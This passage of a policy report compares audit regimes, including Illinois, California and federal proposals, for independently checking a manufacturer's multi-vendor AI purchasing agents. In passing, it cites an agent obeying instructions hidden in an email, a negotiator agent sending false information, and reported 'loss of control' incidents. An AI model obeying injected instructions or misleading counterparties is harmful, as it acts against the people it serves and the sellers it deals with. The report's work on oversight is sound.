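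- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
- Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor can't stop a release. It also checks whether a developer follows the act and the developer's own published safety framework, which is closer to auditing a process than testing a product, so a developer with a flawed model could pass.

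If all three of the manufacturer's vendors are large enough, each will get a yearly audit, perhaps from a different auditor. None of the auditors will have any reason to read the manufacturer's instructions to its agents, which is the same kind of gap that let the valve fault through.

### California: rules for checkers that nobody has to hire

California's two laws, both signed on September 9, 2026, regulate auditors more than developers. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 1, 2028, how it will designate "independent verification organizations," according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Companies, universities and nonprofits can apply.

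The wording suits a multi-vendor system better than the Illinois act's does. A designated organization assesses the risks of "an AI system or model," and the agency must consider how well the organization can do this for a system in operation. The text would not prevent such an organization from testing the planner, negotiator and approver together. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These groups would be a sensible place to agree on shared tests for how one vendor's agent communicates with another's.

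But the law doesn't require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire one of these organizations. The main incentive is a clause on lawsuits. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If the negotiator sends a seller false information and the seller sues, the manufacturer could point to its audit, and might find that worth paying for.

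A designated organization may accept payment at market rates from the party it assesses, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. It must report each year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but it has no duty to publish its findings about a client.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which assesses controls a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary check of whether three agents buy the right number of brackets is probably not a covered audit, so anyone could still sell such a check.

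Some of the registry's rules would be useful in the manufacturer's contract anyway. An auditor can't evaluate a system that it materially designed, built or ran for the client, which would rule out a contractor that connected the agents. The auditor must also report any material gaps in the information or access it had. In a multi-vendor system, the report would show which vendor refused to cooperate.

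Other rules are weaker. The final law bars an auditor from taking a job with a client during the audit but not afterward. An earlier version of the bill would have continued the ban for 12 months after the audit. The Air Force's similar ban for nuclear software lasts at least three years.

Independence under AB 1405 also means mainly independence from the client, which here would be the manufacturer. But the checker needs to be independent of the three vendors too. A firm that earned most of its income from the approver's vendor would be a poor judge of whether the approver or the planner had caused a bad payment. A general ban on business relationships that would impair the auditor's objectivity might cover this, but the law doesn't mention a client's suppliers.

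Licensed accountants have an easier route because the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's own standards. They may have an advantage with a purchasing system because they have long checked that the person who can change a supplier's bank details can't also approve payments to that supplier. Letting one person do both is close to the weakness that lets the negotiator and the approver pay a thief. Accountants would need help testing models whose answers vary from run to run.

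### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one of these organizations for ongoing assessment (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

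The bill described in *Congress moves at tech pace* would require organizations applying to be auditors to show independence from the AI industry as a whole, not just from the client. That is the right test for an organization that checks several vendors' models. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the auditors had stayed independent.

Commerce would have to revoke an organization's license if models the organization had verified turned out to carry too much catastrophic risk. The organization could keep its license by showing that it had reported the weakness and that the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the organization a strong reason to report weaknesses, but it might also lead the organization to log every conceivable problem to protect itself.

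This bill would also place its duties on the company that trains the model, and it has the same exception as the Illinois act for harm in combination with other software.

| Law or pledge | Who has the duty | What the outsider examines | Does it reach the purchasing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | The developer's compliance and internal controls | No, only the vendors, one at a time |
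| California SB 813 | The state agency, and organizations that want designation | An AI system or model | Only if the manufacturer chooses to hire a checker |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor | Controls needed to comply with state law | Only if a state law requires such controls |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very large developers of frontier models | The developer's risk framework and safeguards | No |
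| White House accord | The six signatories | Each company's own controls | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company's models and safeguards | No |

### One testing firm for two developers

Meta and Google both had test incidents in 2026 that involved the same outside testing firm. Few firms can do this work, so two large developers may well hire the same one, and a mistake in its methods or equipment could then affect both at once. The overlap alone doesn't prove that the firm caused either incident.

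Suppose any testing firm has a 20% chance of missing a certain kind of fault, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in an email. If the manufacturer's three vendors each hire a different firm, and the firms' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the vendors all use one firm, with the same method each time, the chance is 20%. The real gap is probably smaller, because different firms tend to have trouble with the same faults, just as the students' programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment tended to fail on the same inputs.

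A shared firm also sees several vendors' models, so it is better placed than three separate firms to notice when two models use the same word differently. The Aerospace Corporation had the same advantage on the Falcon 9 launch.

The manufacturer can get some of both benefits by having one checker test the whole system and a second checker repeat a sample of the tests with different tools. The manufacturer should also ask any testing firm how it checks its own equipment. NASA's team, for example, checks its simulators.

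### A center on the Aerospace Corporation's pattern

No federally funded research center exists specifically to check AI systems built from several vendors' models. Such a center could keep its staff for many years, and if its rules resembled those for existing centers, it could see confidential data from competing suppliers. AI vendors might give it information that they would refuse to give a commercial firm that also worked for their rivals.

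The Aerospace Corporation took in about $287,000 per employee in fiscal 2023, and the Fairmont program's 2024 budget was roughly $157,000 per current staff member. At those rates, a center of 100 people would cost between $16 million and $29 million a year. That is a small sum for the government, but at the Goddard experiment's rate, checking one purchasing system costs $320,000 to $360,000 a year, so even $29 million would cover only 80 to 90 of them.

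The center would do more good by building things that other checkers could use. It could publish the reference agents that Li and colleagues proposed, which each vendor would test its model against once. It could also keep a library of integration defects, with company names removed, so that later integrators could check for problems such as a price limit sent without a quantity.

The center should probably do its first full checks on the government's own systems. A federal agency that connects several vendors' agents has the same problem as the manufacturer, and the government has a clear reason to pay for the checks. The center's findings would still be only advisory, as Aerospace's are before a launch.

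### The candidates side by side

| Candidate | Who pays | Access | Can it publish? | Can it stop a release? | Has it tested a multi-vendor system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | What developers agree to provide | Yes, within its agreements | No | No clear public example |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US taxpayers | What developers agree to provide | Yes, within its agreements | No | No clear public example |
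| EU AI Office | The EU budget | It can demand information about a model | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets | Yes, for a model | No clear public example |
| METR and similar evaluators | Varies; METR has relied mainly on donations | At OpenAI, code, training data and unreleased models | Yes, if they keep editorial control | No | No clear public example |
| Commercial testing firms | The client | What the client and vendors allow | Only if the contract allows it | No | Unknown, since clients can keep reports private |
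| Illinois auditors | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary | The developer publishes a redacted report | No | Not under the act; audits begin in 2028 |
| California verification organizations | The assessed party may pay | Set by contract | No duty to publish findings | No | Not under the law; designation rules are due by 2028 |
| A new federally funded center | The federal government | Potentially broad | The sponsoring agency would probably decide | No | It doesn't exist yet |
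| The manufacturer's own team | The manufacturer | All instructions and logs, but not the inside of the models | The manufacturer decides | It can recommend switching the system off, and the manufacturer can do so | Any such tests are probably private |

The EU AI Office is the only outside body in the table that can keep a model off the market. The manufacturer can't do that, but it can stop using a model at any time, which is enough for its own system.

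### The argument for a public body

A vendor can refuse a customer's request for information much more easily than a regulator's. A public body with legal powers could require all three vendors to announce updates, keep old versions running and supply test copies, and it wouldn't have to please any of them to stay in business. Public authorities can also impose consequences after incidents. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control."

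One objection to giving a public body the role is that US policy is moving the other way. Crowell & Moring note that the president described the accord as "self-policing." Officials can also weaken the public bodies they oversee. In 2025, a single order cut the staff of the Pentagon's test director to 46. A statute with protected funding might help, but section 139 already required adequate staffing and didn't prevent the cut.

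A second difficulty is the number of systems. There are a handful of frontier developers, and a public institute could know them all, but any company that rents a few models can become an integrator. No government is likely to inspect every company's purchasing system, and few people would want it to. A public body is therefore suited to handling the vendors, the shared tests and a small number of dangerous systems, such as one that controls a power grid.

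### The argument for licensed private checkers

If thousands of manufacturers want checks, new private firms will open to meet the demand, and manufacturers could use licenses to identify those with competent staff and no obvious conflict of interest. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presented the bill as California acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Supporters of AB 1405 compared its auditors to the accountants who check a company's books.

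The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature," according to Citizen Portal's account of a committee hearing. It argued that there were no objective standards yet for judging AI auditors, and that a registry without them would encourage inconsistent work and cause distrust. The two California laws partly address this objection, because the state must publish its criteria for verification organizations a year before registration becomes mandatory. But AB 1405 requires auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available," and there may be few by 2029 for systems that combine several vendors' agents.

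Any standards will also become outdated quickly. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could revoke a license for obsolete methods. This is sensible, but they would need to understand the new methods before the auditors did.

The oldest objection is that when the client chooses and pays the checker, a strict firm may lose business to a lenient one, even if no contract mentions the result. The Illinois act and SB 813 ban payments tied to findings, but neither could easily prevent a client from hiring a different checker the next year. The problem is smaller when the client is the manufacturer than when it is an AI vendor, because the manufacturer loses its own money if the check misses a fault, while a vendor may want a clean report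 to show regulators and customers. The problem is larger when the losses would fall on others, such as the sellers the negotiator deals with.

### The argument for the manufacturer's own team

Only the manufacturer can see the whole purchasing system, and this knowledge matters most for validation. Its staff know that the factory needs 500 brackets by Friday, and they can read every agent's instructions and logs without asking permission. They can also test an update the day it arrives, whereas an outside firm might take weeks to schedule a visit.

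The weakness of an in-house team is that the manufacturer is also the integrator. Reporting to the board's audit committee would protect the team from the purchasing director, but its members would still share the company's habits and might hesitate to embarrass a colleague. They also couldn't look inside the models, and because they would check only one system, they wouldn't learn from other companies' failures.

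Another problem is that, at the Shuttle's rate of spending, the manufacturer could afford only a fifth of one full-time checker. Keeping a part-time checker skilled would be hard, and that person would probably have other duties in the department under review.

For an ordinary purchasing system, the manufacturer's own team still looks like the best place to start, because no outside body has both the access and the duty to do the work. An outside firm could then test the team once a year by putting 20 faulty orders into the test copy of the system and counting how many the team caught. The firm should write the orders itself and not tell the team what is wrong with them, since a team that knew the faults in advance would catch them all. It should report the count to the audit committee.
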